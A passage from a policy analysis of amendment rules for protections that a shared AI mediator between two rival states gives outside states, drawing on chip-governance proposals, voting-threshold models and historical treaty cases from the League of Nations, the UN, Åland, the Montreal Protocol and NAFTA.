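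The example also leaves out bargains that cover more than one issue. If A cares mainly about chips and the outsiders mainly about river water, they might all accept a weaker chip protection together with a stronger one for rivers. Requiring joint consent would then block fewer changes than the example suggests.

### Evidence from national constitutions

Scholars disagree about whether amendment rules have the effects that such models predict. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) describes a study of 790 past and present constitutions by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. They found that the difficulty of the amendment procedure did not explain how often countries amended their constitutions. A country's habit of amending seemed to explain it better.

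Tsebelis objects that they measured this habit by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which comes close to explaining amendments by earlier amendments. They also included dictatorships, where the written procedure may be irrelevant, and counted trivial amendments the same as important ones. He built an index of rigidity for 94 democracies and weighted amendments by their significance. Countries with rigid rules made fewer significant amendments, while the number varied more among countries with flexible rules, since such rules allow change but don't cause it.

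If Tsebelis is right, C can take some comfort from a strict amendment rule and need not assume that A and B will use a loose one. But his reason for leaving out dictatorships should worry C. A written procedure constrains a government when somebody can hold it to that procedure, and C may have no court or electorate that can hold A and B to theirs.

### A proposal for updating the rules on AI chips

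*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how several states could share vetoes over rules built into AI chips. Each chip would have a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing and can refuse computations that break the rules, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks. The proposal is only an analogy because it governs chips rather than a mediator, but the paper's appendix on changing the rules deals with many of the problems that A, B and C would face.

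In the basic version, a chip accepts an update to its rules only if every member of a small group of major states, or groups of states, has signed it with a cryptographic key. Smaller states could share a key, which would give them a reason to join. A mediator could have three keys, one each for A, B and the outsiders, and reject any new text without all three signatures. Changes would then require joint consent technically as well as legally.

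Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this has a drawback. A new restriction needs every signature, so the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. In the example above, A decides how far the others can restore a worthless protection. Adding approvers also slows updates, which is awkward when the technology changes quickly.

Every update would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip that hadn't received a newer one by then would lock itself. This would prevent owners from quietly keeping old rules. But it would also let one approver demand concessions by refusing to sign any update, since the others' chips would eventually lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, postpone the expiry of the current rules.

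It is difficult to decide how many signatures an extension should require. If one is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension requires two signatures out of three, two approvers can refuse together and make demands of the third. Having chips report which version of the rules they are running would help to expose secret extensions, but a state could claim that it had lost some of its chips.

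The appendix adds three possible limits on later updates:

- A chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a baseline rule set that always permits small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.
- Rules about future rules could forbid certain updates for good, such as those that put a particular state at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define this precisely enough for a chip to check.
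- A ratchet would allow changes in one direction only. In their version the rules could become more permissive but never stricter, so chip owners would not have to fear the next update.

In *Part II* of the series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say that different kinds of update could need different approvers, and that an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. In a mediator with both features, if A and B needed the outsiders' key to weaken a protection but not to change the list of keyholders, they could remove the outsiders from the list and then weaken the protection. The rule for changing the amendment rule must therefore be at least as strict as the amendment rule.

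A veto can also prevent repairs. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw. Similarly, if A found wording that got harmful clauses past the mediator, it could use its key to block the correction, and C would suffer for as long as A refused.

The two systems differ most in how easily a state can leave. State A could stop using the mediator in a day, but a state that wanted to escape the chip rules would have to stockpile chips without the secure processor, which takes time and gives others a chance to respond.

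### How many votes it takes to block a change

A group that does not want to give every member a veto can set a voting threshold instead. If a change needs k of n votes to pass, its opponents need n − k + 1 votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one too few because it leaves k votes in favour, enough for the change to pass.

In a small body, a one-vote difference in the number needed to block a change can decide who has control. Suppose that rivals A and B have two votes each, three blocs of outsiders have one each, and a change needs six of the seven votes. Blocking takes two votes, because one vote against still leaves the six needed to pass. Each rival can therefore block a change alone, but the outsiders need two blocs to do so. Aarne and Petrie's formula, n − k, puts the number needed to block at one, which would incorrectly give every bloc a veto.

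| Votes required out of seven | Votes needed to block | Can one rival block alone? | Which outsiders can block without a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | One | Yes | Any one bloc |
| Six | Two | Yes | Any two blocs |
| Five | Three | No | All three blocs together |
| Four | Four | No | None |

Each rival can block a change only if passing it takes six or seven votes. With a threshold of five, B and the three blocs could pass a change over A's objection. With a threshold of four, A and B could amend the text without any outsider's vote.

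The choice between six and seven matters a good deal to C. With a threshold of six, A and B can weaken a protection if they win over two of the three blocs, perhaps by offering them chips taken from the states in the third. A threshold of seven would prevent this as long as C's bloc sided with C, but it would also let any bloc stop an improvement that everybody else wanted.

The blocs' internal voting rules also affect which changes can pass. If each of the three blocs has 60 member states and decides by majority, two blocs can approve a change with 31 votes each. A and B could then weaken the protections with the support of 62 of the 180 outside states, even if the other 118 objected.

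If the blocs decided by consensus instead, a single member could keep its bloc from voting. A change needs six of all seven votes, not six sevenths of the votes cast, so a bloc that doesn't vote has the same effect as one that votes no. Two such blocs would protect C from a cut, but they would also block updates to an outdated text.

A lower threshold would make it easier to repair a protection that events had made worthless. If all three blocs want 8 on the scale from 0 to 10 and the protection has fallen to 0, a change that needs six votes needs A's agreement, so the new level will be below 2. A five-vote rule would let B and the blocs raise it to almost 6 without A. It would not make a cut from 4 any easier, because A and B have only four votes between them. The outsiders should therefore prefer a threshold of five, though A would object that it had lost control.

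*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* finds a similar pattern among seven legislators whose positions are spread along a line. A five-vote rule prevents changes to any policy between the positions of the third and fifth legislators, and a six-vote rule extends that range to the second and sixth. In the chapter's example, opinion then shifts so far that three of the seven are beyond the old extreme. The five-vote rule permits a small change, but the six-vote rule permits none because the second legislator has not moved. If six votes were required, A could similarly block a repair after everyone else had seen the need for it.

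### When the parties cannot agree

The fallback rule determines what happens when the parties cannot agree on a change or a renewal. Suppose the protections last three years and renewing them requires joint consent. The table again uses the original three players and a protection currently at 4.

| If there is no agreement | What joint consent can produce | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| The old text stays | 4 | Outsiders when the rivals want a cut, A when the text is out of date |
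| The protections lapse to 0 | A level below 2 | A |
| A strict baseline of 10 applies | A level between 6 and 8 | Outsiders, unless a rival leaves |
| The mediator stops | Whatever all three prefer to a stoppage | Whoever can best do without it |

A lapse weakens the outsiders' veto the most. Although they have to sign any renewal, the protection falls from 4 to below 2, because A can wait for it to expire and then offer them slightly more than nothing. A clause that ended the protections every three years would give A most of what it wanted, even if it looked like a routine opportunity for review. B would be slightly worse off, since it prefers 4 to anything below 2, so the rule favours the rival that wants the least protection.

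The strict baseline, under which the mediator could draft nothing that reduced an outsider's supply until the parties agreed, reverses the pressure. A and B would gladly accept 8, and the outsiders could hold out for at least 6, because 6 is as far from 8 as 10 is. This works only while A and B prefer such a text to leaving.

If the mediator stops, the result depends on what each side would lose. Suppose A would accept a protection level of up to 5 to keep the mediator running, B would accept up to 6, and the outsiders would accept no less than 3. They can agree on any level from 3 to 5. If A's own AI then improves so much that A will accept no more than 2, no level is acceptable to both A and the outsiders, and the mediator stays off unless the outsiders give way. If the two rivals have kept a copy without the protections, they would lose little more from a stoppage than the legitimacy they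 had gained.

A majority extension like the one for chips would let any two of the three keyholders, A, B and the outsiders, keep the old text in force. A would rather let the protection lapse, but B would join the outsiders in extending it, because the old text, at 4, is only one point from the 3 that B wants, and everything below 2 is further away. C's chip supply would therefore depend on a small difference in what B wants. If B wanted 2.5 instead of 3, it would do better to refuse the extension and settle on something between 1 and 2. The outsiders would be safer if they could extend the old text with their key alone, which has almost the same effect as never letting it expire.

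### Why temporary changes should expire

Expiry is more useful for temporary exceptions to the protections. Suppose a fire destroys A's largest chip factory, and for one year even the outsiders think 3 is a more reasonable level than 4. If a cut to 3 lasts until everyone agrees to reverse it, the outsiders should expect it to be permanent, because A and B will have no reason to go back up to 4. So they may refuse a cut that all three players would prefer for that year. If the cut expires after 12 months and the old level returns, they can safely agree. A would need the same assurance before it accepted a temporary increase.

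Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study this problem mathematically. In the basic model, from an earlier version of the article (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010), two players choose repeatedly between two options while their preferences change at random. The last option chosen stays in place unless both agree to switch. Each player will therefore accept a worse outcome today to have a better fallback tomorrow, so they disagree more often than their present interests would justify. If they are patient enough, they may never agree on a change, even when their preferences are very similar.

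In the earlier version, Dziuda and Loeper also find that a fixed fallback increases the players' total benefit under fairly mild conditions, and they suggest an automatic expiry clause as one way to provide it. Raising the number of votes required makes the problem worse, because more players have to agree and each votes more defensively. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) adds that this defensive voting increases when circumstances change a lot. Requiring joint consent over a fast-moving technology would combine a demanding voting rule with unstable circumstances.

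C can't tell from these results which fallback to accept. Total benefit can rise even if one player loses, and a fixed fallback can be 0 as well as 4. Dziuda and Loeper find that in some cases each player would even prefer to let the other decide everything, but two rival states would hardly agree to that. The case for expiry is strongest when a temporary change gives way to a lasting text that already protects C. The MIRI draft's emergency changes, which lapse after 30 days unless its Council approves them, follow this pattern.

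### Making protections easy to strengthen and hard to weaken

C might ask for a rule that makes protections easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. This would be the reverse of Aarne and Petrie's ratchet, which only allows rules to be loosened because it is meant to reassure the people they restrict.

The two rivals keep control only if each can still block a stronger protection, even one the outsiders want. "Easy" strengthening could still mean that A and B may strengthen a protection by themselves but need the outsiders' approval to weaken it. On the scale from 0 to 10, this permits no new changes, since outsiders who want 8 would approve any increase up to 8 anyway. But it saves time, because A and B could add repair services to the list without waiting for a council vote.

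If the rivals could bypass the outsiders whenever a change strengthens the protections, they would gain by claiming that a change does so. Someone would have to judge that claim, even though some changes help one outsider at another's expense.

Suppose D, like C, normally buys 100,000 chips a year and is guaranteed at least 75,000. (This ignores C's small supply from elsewhere.) After a factory fire, A and B have 160,000 chips for C and D and plan to send 80,000 to each. They then amend the text to raise C's minimum to 85,000. The wording of D's protection is unchanged, and A and B still obey it, but D now gets 75,000 chips instead of 80,000.

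Under a test based on wording, this change would count as a strengthening because no state's minimum has fallen. Such a test is quick and hard to manipulate, but it misses D's loss. A test based on effects would include that loss, but very few changes would qualify for the easier procedure, since most protections disadvantage some outsider in some way.

Even a change that affects only C can be hard to classify as strengthening or weakening its protections. On a scale from 0 to 10, a higher score is stronger, but real protections have several parts, and a change can strengthen some while weakening others. For example, A and B might replace C's minimum supply of chips with guaranteed access to computing power in their own data centres. C's hospitals might welcome this because they would have less equipment to maintain, while its defence ministry would hate to run its software on A's machines.

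Each of the obvious judges has a drawback. A and B could use the label to reward C for its friendship and punish D. A majority of the outsiders' council might do the same if C had more friends there. The mediator could estimate D's loss in minutes, but it would be judging a change to its own rules. A court would be more independent but probably much too slow.

Outsiders' objections might largely determine which amendments need a vote. A and B would publish each amendment, and it would take effect after 30 days unless an outside state said that the change would harm it. If D objected, the amendment would go to the outsiders' body for a vote, without anyone first ruling on whether D was right. If the amendment lowered D's own minimum, D would also have to consent. B could still ask a friendly state to object to a protection that B had publicly supported, but the objection would only delay the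 protection until the vote.

A one-way rule also makes mistakes hard to undo. If A and B add repair services to the list and find that the new protection blocks harmless deals, they will need the outsiders' approval to remove it. Knowing this, they may not add repair services at all. A trial period would reduce the risk. The new protection could lapse after two years, and the earlier text return, unless A and B made it permanent. A and B would then be more willing to try it, though C could not count on repairs after the second year.

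## Can joint consent keep both control and legitimacy?

In theory, joint consent keeps both control and legitimacy. Both rivals keep control because either can refuse a change. The arrangement is legitimate because they cannot weaken C's protection without the approval of a body that represents the outsiders, such as an elected council.

C would still want to know whether such a rule holds when a government badly wants to end it. States have several times accepted that they could not change a group's protections without another body's approval. None of these cases involved an AI system, and most restrained one state rather than two rivals, so they are only analogies.

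### Poland and the League Council

When Poland regained its independence after the First World War, about a third of its people belonged to minorities, mainly Ukrainians, Jews, Belarusians and Germans. The victorious powers required it to sign a treaty that gave these minorities equal rights, including the right to run their own schools.

Article 12 of the *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* (1919) put these promises under the guarantee of the League of Nations. Any change needed the assent of a majority of the League's Council. The five victorious powers agreed to accept any change that majority approved, so none of them could block one alone. A change also needed Poland's agreement, because Poland was a party to the treaty. Poland therefore had control, and the Council stood in for the minorities, who had no vote.

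The amendment rule stayed in force even as supervision broke down. In September 1934 Poland proposed that every member of the League accept the same duties towards minorities, according to *The League from Year to Year* (League of Nations, 1935). Poland complained, with some reason, that the treaties protected minorities in some countries and gave those in others no protection. On 13 September its foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League's Assembly that until a general system existed, Poland would refuse all cooperation with international bodies in supervising its treatment of minorities.

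Britain, France and Italy replied the next day that no state could release itself from such obligations on its own. In committee, delegates noted that the minorities treaties had their own amendment procedure, which only the Council could start. Poland did not press its proposal to a vote, because the Assembly could adopt it only unanimously.

So the 1919 text stayed unchanged. Beck promised that Polish law would keep protecting the minorities, but the League could no longer check whether it did. That year the Council had dealt with a petition about licences to sell alcohol in Poland, a local grievance that it could hardly investigate without the Polish government's help.

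Poland probably also wanted to deny the Soviet Union a say over the treatment of Ukrainians and Belarusians in eastern Poland. The Soviet Union would have gained that say five days after Beck's speech, when it joined the League and took a permanent seat on the Council. A and B would run a similar risk if the membership of the outsiders' council could change after they signed. They could fairly claim a veto over the council's election rules, though not over who wins.

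### South West Africa and the United Nations

South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations. Article 7 of the mandate required the League Council's consent for any change to its terms. The League dissolved itself in April 1946, and in December the UN General Assembly refused to let South Africa annex the territory. South Africa then claimed that the mandate had lapsed with the League.

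The International Court of Justice rejected this claim in *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), an advisory opinion that the Assembly had requested. South Africa's authority over the territory came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, so had that authority. The judges held by 12 votes to 2 that the League's supervisory role had passed to the UN, and unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status without the UN's consent.

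They had three grounds for this:

1. Article 7 had given the power to approve changes to the same body that supervised the mandate, and that body's successor was now the Assembly.
2. The UN Charter gave the Assembly the power to approve changes to trusteeship agreements, which were the nearest equivalent.
3. South Africa had itself submitted the annexation to the Assembly's judgment in 1946.

The rule therefore stayed in force after the body it named was gone, but only because a court found a substitute four years later. A treaty for the mediator should name a successor to the outsiders' council. Otherwise A and B could stop paying for the council, wait for it to close and claim that they no longer needed its consent.

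A new approver can also change who has control. The League Council normally decided unanimously, and South Africa argued that it had been able to vote there on questions about its own mandate. The Assembly decided by a two-thirds majority. South Africa objected that this made the supervision stricter, but the court upheld the Assembly's voting rule in *Voting Procedure on Questions relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955).

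South Africa did not comply, maintaining that an advisory opinion was not binding. It had told the UN in 1949 that it would send no more information about the territory, according to United Nations Peacekeeping's *Historical background*. In 1966 the Assembly declared the mandate at an end. The court accepted this in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), reasoning that a party can end a treaty without the consent of another party that has seriously breached it. By 13 votes to 2, it held that South Africa's presence was illegal.

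The Assembly had no power to make South Africa leave. The Security Council could have ordered sanctions, but Britain and the United States opposed mandatory ones and could veto them, as South African History Online explains. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that South Africa agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops in return for Cuba's promise to withdraw its own from Angola. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, nearly 40 years after the first opinion.

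Because UN consent was required, South Africa never obtained lawful title to the territory, and other states had a legal reason to refuse to recognise its rule. But the inhabitants lived under apartheid in the meantime. A similar protection would be little help to C if it went unenforced for 40 years while C's hospitals had no chips.

### An approver with an American veto

The UN Charter required joint approval of the terms for governing each trust territory. These territories were mostly former League of Nations mandates that the UN supervised on the way to self-government or independence. Under Article 79, the states directly concerned had to agree on the terms and any amendment, and the UN then had to approve them. The General Assembly handled this approval under Article 85, but the Security Council handled it under Article 83 for any area that the trusteeship agreement designated as strategic.

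The exception suited the United States, which had captured the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands from Japan and wanted to keep bases there. As the governing power, it could already refuse any amendment. Article 83 moved all of the UN's functions in strategic areas to the Security Council, so the United States could also veto decisions about its conduct in the islands, whereas in the Assembly it would have had only one vote. In 1947 the islands became the only strategic trust territory.

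The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, nearly all under the trusteeship. Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the tests, but they continued. The islanders had no vote on the terms, and the body that might have spoken for them could not override an American veto. If A had a veto inside the outsiders' council, joint consent would give C just as little say over the terms.

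The exception had a disadvantage for the United States, because it gave the Soviet Union a veto too. In 1986 Washington declared the trusteeship over for most of the islands, but the Security Council did not approve this until December 1990.

### Two rules that lasted

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands in Finland with about 30,000 inhabitants. In 1921 the Council of the League of Nations confirmed Finland's sovereignty over the islands, and Finland promised to protect the islanders' language and customs. The Council was also to supervise these promises, but that supervision ended with the League. The islands are still autonomous, and their parliament can now veto changes to their autonomy.

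Under section 69 of Åland's present autonomy law, only matching decisions of the Finnish and Åland parliaments can change it. Finland's parliament has to follow the procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's has to approve by two thirds of the votes cast. Despite needing each other's agreement, the two sides replaced the original 1920 law in 1951 and again in 1991, though they then spent years discussing a further overhaul.

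The islanders could also use their consent to bargain. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the membership treaty applied to Åland only because Åland's parliament agreed, and the islands kept their restrictions on who may buy land. C could bargain in a similar way if A and B needed its written consent to a deeper cut.

Åland shows that a small group can hold a veto for generations without paralysing a much larger partner. But the Finnish government has strong reasons to obey its own law, and Sweden would notice if it didn't, so the example doesn't establish that two hostile governments would respect such a veto.

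The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has two procedures for change. An adjustment, such as a faster phase-out of a chemical already on the list, needs no ratification and binds every party about six months after official notice. The parties first try to reach consensus on it. If that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

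The two majorities were a concession. In the original text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the industrial countries. The parties replaced this test in 1990, when they also set up a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. They have since made several rounds of adjustments by consensus, and all 198 parties have stayed.

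The Protocol would not give A the control it wants. The vetoes belong to groups of states, as they do in the Seabed Authority's chambers, so an adjustment could bind the United States or China over its objection. States probably accept this because an adjustment can change only the amount and timing of cuts to chemicals they have already agreed to control. A state that left the Protocol would also face restrictions on trading these chemicals with the remaining parties.

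| Case | Who must agree to a change | Did the restrained state have control? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish minorities | Poland and a majority of the League Council | Yes | Text unchanged, cooperation ended in 1934 |
| South West Africa | South Africa and the League Council, later the UN | Yes, until it breached the mandate | No lawful annexation, but South African rule until 1990 |
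| Strategic trust territory | The United States and the Security Council | Yes, with a second veto in the Council | Terms lasted, but the islanders could not stop the nuclear tests |
| Åland | The Finnish and Åland parliaments | Yes | Autonomy still in force, with two new laws by agreement |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Two thirds of the parties, with majorities of both groups, if consensus fails | No, only groups of states | Repeated tightening by consensus |

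Neither Poland nor South Africa lawfully obtained the change it wanted. But both already governed the people concerned and could stop cooperating with the body that had to approve changes, because that body could not force them to continue. In Åland and under the Montreal Protocol, the restrained governments had more to lose by ignoring the rule. Five cases can't prove that this difference explains the outcomes, but they suggest that C should consider what A and B would lose by ignoring the protections, as well as who can veto an amendment.

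### What joint consent is worth to the rivals

A simple model with invented numbers shows when A and B would want joint consent. Suppose a shared mediator with no protections is worth 100 to A and B together. Using separate AIs would be worth 70, because neither state would trust the other's drafts. Protections block some deals that A and B would have liked, which lowers the mediator's value to them by 20. Outsiders' acceptance would add 30 if outsiders were certain that the protections would last, or 30*c* if they put the chance at *c*.

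If only A and B can amend the protections, outsiders expect little, so *c* is 0.2. If only outsiders can amend them, *c* is 1, but there is a 0.4 chance that they will expand the protections and the rivals will lose 60. Under joint consent, *c* is 0.9, and delays and deadlock cause a loss of 5.

| Who can amend | Calculation | Value to A and B | Value if full acceptance is worth only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
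| A and B | 100 − 20 + 30 × 0.2 | 86 | 84 |
| Outsiders | 100 − 20 + 30 × 1 − 0.4 × 60 | 86 | 76 |
| A, B and outsiders (joint consent) | 100 − 20 + 30 × 0.9 − 5 | 102 | 93 |
| No protections to amend | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With these numbers, joint consent is the only way of sharing the power that leaves A and B better off than having no protections. But this holds only if full acceptance is worth at least about 28 to them, which is close to the 30 assumed here. If it is worth 20, joint consent gives them 93 and they prefer a mediator without protections.

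The result depends just as much on *c*. If full acceptance is worth 30, joint consent beats having no protections only when *c* is above about 0.83. An outsider that remembered Poland and South Africa might well put *c* lower, since an amendment rule covers only changes to the text. At 0.8, A and B would get 99, which gives them a slight reason to do without protections.

The model also undervalues the rivals' own arrangement. It subtracts the full 20 for blocked deals even when A and B can amend a protection as soon as it gets in their way. If the protections have only a 0.2 chance of lasting, the expected loss is nearer 4, and A and B get 102 by keeping the amending power. The same correction raises joint consent to 104, so its advantage shrinks from 16 to 2, and it disappears if the loss from deadlock is 7 instead of 5. However, outsiders might give nothing for a protection that they expect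 to vanish when they need it, in which case A and B would get 96.

The rivals would also react if outsiders made a costly expansion. They would get only 50, less than the 70 they could get from separate AIs, so they would leave. Leaving limits their loss, but outsiders who foresaw it could no longer be certain that the protections would last. If *c* falls to 0.6, the outsiders' arrangement is worth about 87, almost the same as before.

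The possibility that A and B will leave also changes which arrangement is best for C. Suppose C gets 75,000 chips a year while the protection lasts and 10,000 otherwise. With the same probabilities, C would get an average of 23,000 chips a year if the rivals hold the amending power, 49,000 if outsiders hold it and the rivals may leave, and 68,500 under joint consent. C would therefore do better sharing the power with the rivals than holding it with only the other outsiders.

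### Each rival has to gain

A and B will each compare its own share with what it could get otherwise, so a higher combined total alone will not persuade them to sign. Suppose each would get 50 from a mediator without protections, but A wants the deals that protections would block more than B does, and B gains more than A from outsiders' acceptance.

| | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protections | 50 | 50 | 100 |
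| Blocked deals | −15 | −5 | −20 |
| Acceptance | +12 | +15 | +27 |
| Deadlock | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Joint consent | 44 | 58 | 102 |
| Separate AIs | 45 | 25 | 70 |

A gets 44 from joint consent and 45 from its own AI, so it would leave even though the two rivals together would lose 32. B would lose 33, so it would pay A to stay. A payment worth slightly more than 1 would be enough if A's only alternative were its own AI. If A could also insist on a mediator without protections, B would have to offer more than 6, and it could afford up to 8.

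Rivals rarely give each other money, but one can compensate the other through the terms of an agreement. B could let A's firms make most of the 65,000 chip sales a year that the protection guarantees to C. A would need some assurance that B wouldn't take the sales back later, so the division of sales should last as long as the protection does.

### A layered arrangement for the chip deal

Much of the burden of joint consent comes from questions that hardly need it. Every few months somebody has to update the list of chips that count as computing hardware, and three-way talks over each new chip would soon exhaust everyone. The Montreal Protocol's two procedures suggest a way to divide the work. A small core of rules could change only by joint consent, while A and B could update technical schedules themselves unless an outsider objects.

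The core would contain what C most needs to rely on:

- the protected interests, such as computing hardware, river water and fish stocks
- the limit of one quarter on cuts to a state's yearly supply of hardware
- the severe harms that no government can waive, such as leaving a people without water
- the rules for electing the outsiders' council, and the body that replaces it if it closes
- the procedure for changing the core and the schedules

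A, B and the council would all have to approve the first core text as well as later changes, so they would share the power to write it too. If they couldn't agree on a change, the old core would stay in force.

The schedules would hold the details that make the core usable. They would list the chips and repair parts that count as hardware, set the method for measuring a year's supply and say how many old chips a new one replaces. The treaty could put the two procedures like this:

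> A change to the core takes effect only when State A, State B and the Outsiders' Council have approved it in writing. A change that lowers a state's guaranteed supply also needs that state's written consent. State A and State B may together change a schedule after 30 days' public notice. If an outside state objects within that time, the old schedule stays in force until the Council approves the change.

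Both rivals keep control in each layer because nothing changes without both signatures. Outsiders can stop an update to a schedule but cannot impose one. If A and B make 20 updates a year and outsiders object to two, the council votes twice instead of 20 times.

Suppose that, in the payoff model, this reduces the payoff lost to deadlock from 5 to 2. Outsiders will trust the protections a little less, because A and B can change some of the text more easily. If *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.85, A and B get 103.5, slightly more than the 102 from joint consent over everything. If *c* falls below 0.8, the loss of trust outweighs the gain from less deadlock. The result therefore depends on whether the schedules can undermine the core.

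### Where the layers could fail

A and B can quite easily undermine the core's limit of one quarter without amending it. Suppose A's firms release a new chip, and A and B state in a schedule that it replaces four old ones. They can then meet their duty to license 65,000 old chips for C with 16,250 new ones. But if the new chip does only twice the work of an old one in C's hospitals, C gets the equivalent of 32,500 old chips from A and B. With its 10,000 from elsewhere, C has 42,500, a cut of more than half.

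C could object, but A and B might still win over a majority of the council. So the treaty should treat an update as a change to the core, which would require C's own consent, if it would lower any state's guaranteed supply by more than, say, 5%, measured in the work the chips can do. The 5% limit must apply to the combined effect of all updates since the last version of the core. If it applied to each update separately, five updates could reduce C's supply from 75,000 chips to the equivalent of about 58,000.

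Someone has to measure that 5%, and A and B will know far more about the new chip than C does. An independent technical panel could test the chip before the 30-day notice period begins. The panel would need samples and data from firms in A and B, which might be slow to provide them for the updates that matter most. The firms would have a reason to hurry if the notice period started only once the panel had what it needed.

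Thirty days is also short for a small state. C may have a few engineers who can read a chip schedule, but a poorer country that buys chips through a neighbour may have none, and it would miss the deadline without knowing that the update affected it. A and B could follow the example of the Montreal Protocol's fund and pay for technical staff who work for the council and warn states about updates that affect them. This would cost little compared with a chip factory, but A and B would have to commit the money years ahead so that they couldn't cut it off after an awkward objection.

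The text above gives only states the right to object, so a people without a state could not do so. The treaty could also let recognised organisations, such as those that represent Indigenous peoples in the Arctic Council, force a vote. A and B would probably resist this if one of the organisations represented a minority within either state.

There must also be a rule for when the council fails to vote. If silence counted as approval, A and B could pass their update by persuading a few members to stay away from a meeting. The text above therefore counts silence as refusal. A badly run council could then leave the schedules years out of date, but a stale schedule usually does C less harm than a hostile one. The exception is when the old list omits a part that C's hospitals have come to need.

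A and B may dislike the public notice more than the possible vote, because an update can reveal what they are planning. If they proposed to take repair parts off the list, C would guess that a deal on repair parts was coming. Rivals who want secrecy might negotiate sensitive deals without the mediator.

The core can also go out of date, for example if C's hospitals switched from chips to AI services run from data centres in A. A and B could not add the new services through a schedule, because the list of protected interests is part of the core. Changing the core would need A's consent, and A profits from selling the services. The core could require A and B to negotiate when an independent review finds that a protection has lost most of its effect, but they would not have to agree.

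## Can the protections be changed without an amendment?

Joint consent stops A and B from rewriting the text alone, but what the mediator refuses to draft can change even if the text stays the same. This can happen if A and B agree on a new reading of the words, if someone makes a new finding about who is harmed, or if engineers retrain or replace the model.

The table applies each of these to the chip protection, which should leave C at least 75,000 of the 100,000 chips it buys each year.

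| What changes | Example | Chips C might still receive |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A and B agree that "supply" includes 40,000 chips in A's data centres that C can rent | 35,000 |
| Findings of fact | A and B report that C's armed forces use 40,000 of its chips, so the protection covers only the other 60,000 | 45,000 |
| The model | An updated mediator fails to recognise an endless "licensing review" as a cut in supply | 10,000 |

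### New readings of old words

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3)(a) also requires the interpreter to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". If A and B are the only parties, they can make such an agreement whenever they like, even if C objects.

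Lawyers disagree about how much weight an agreement of this kind has. Zarbiyev (2024) points out that the convention requires interpreters to consider it but does not make it controlling. The International Law Commission wrote in 1966 that such an agreement "must be read into the treaty", but its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) explain that this did not mean the agreement overrides everything else. A later agreement is good evidence of what the parties mean, but an interpreter weighs it together with the treaty's words, context and purpose, unless the parties have made it binding.

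A new reading can also go so far that it amounts to an amendment, which would need the council's approval. C would find this hard to show, because the final conclusions in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) presume that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it. In its commentary, the International Law Commission observes that states and courts usually give the parties wide scope to interpret, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, and accepts that the line between interpretation and amendment is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix".

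There are limits to how far interpretation can change the protections. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has rejected readings that would change an obligation. States negotiating the Vienna Convention voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to drop an article that would have let parties modify a treaty by how they applied it. A tribunal might therefore reject the claim that rented chips count as C's supply, because A could cut off the rental at any time and the protection exists to prevent that. But it would probably accept that a university cluster used partly for defence research falls outside "civilian use", because the words can have that meaning.

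A and B may even be able to bypass their own amendment procedure. In a 2010 judgment that the International Law Commission cites, the International Court of Justice held that Argentina and Uruguay were entitled to depart from the procedures in their river treaty by an appropriate agreement. If A and B had promised each other to seek the council's approval, they could likewise release each other from that promise, unless outsiders held a right that A and B could not revoke. The simplest remedy is for some outside states to join the treaty, because A and B could then no longer claim that an agreement between the two of them was an agreement "between the parties".

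### How three governments narrowed a protection

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) shows how quickly governments can use a joint reading. Its Chapter 11 let a company from one member country bring a claim against another member before a panel of arbitrators. Article 1105 required members to give foreign investments treatment in accordance with international law, including "fair and equitable treatment". The companies had rights under the agreement but were not parties to it, so their position was somewhat like C's, except that they could complain to a tribunal and their own governments had helped to write the rules.

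Pope & Talbot, an American timber company with sawmills in British Columbia, brought a claim over how Canada allocated its lumber export quotas. In April 2001 the tribunal held that Article 1105 entitled investors to fair treatment beyond the minimum that customary international law requires. All three governments could expect to face claims under this reading.

The trade ministers of the United States, Mexico and Canada responded in less than four months. On 31 July 2001, they adopted the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions*, which limited "fair and equitable treatment" to the minimum standard under customary international law. An amendment would have required approval under each country's legal procedures, but an interpretation needed only the ministers' agreement. Article 1131(2) also made the interpretation binding on tribunals, which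 the Vienna Convention alone would not have guaranteed. In a joint statement, the Commission presented its interpretations as contributing to an efficient and transparent process.

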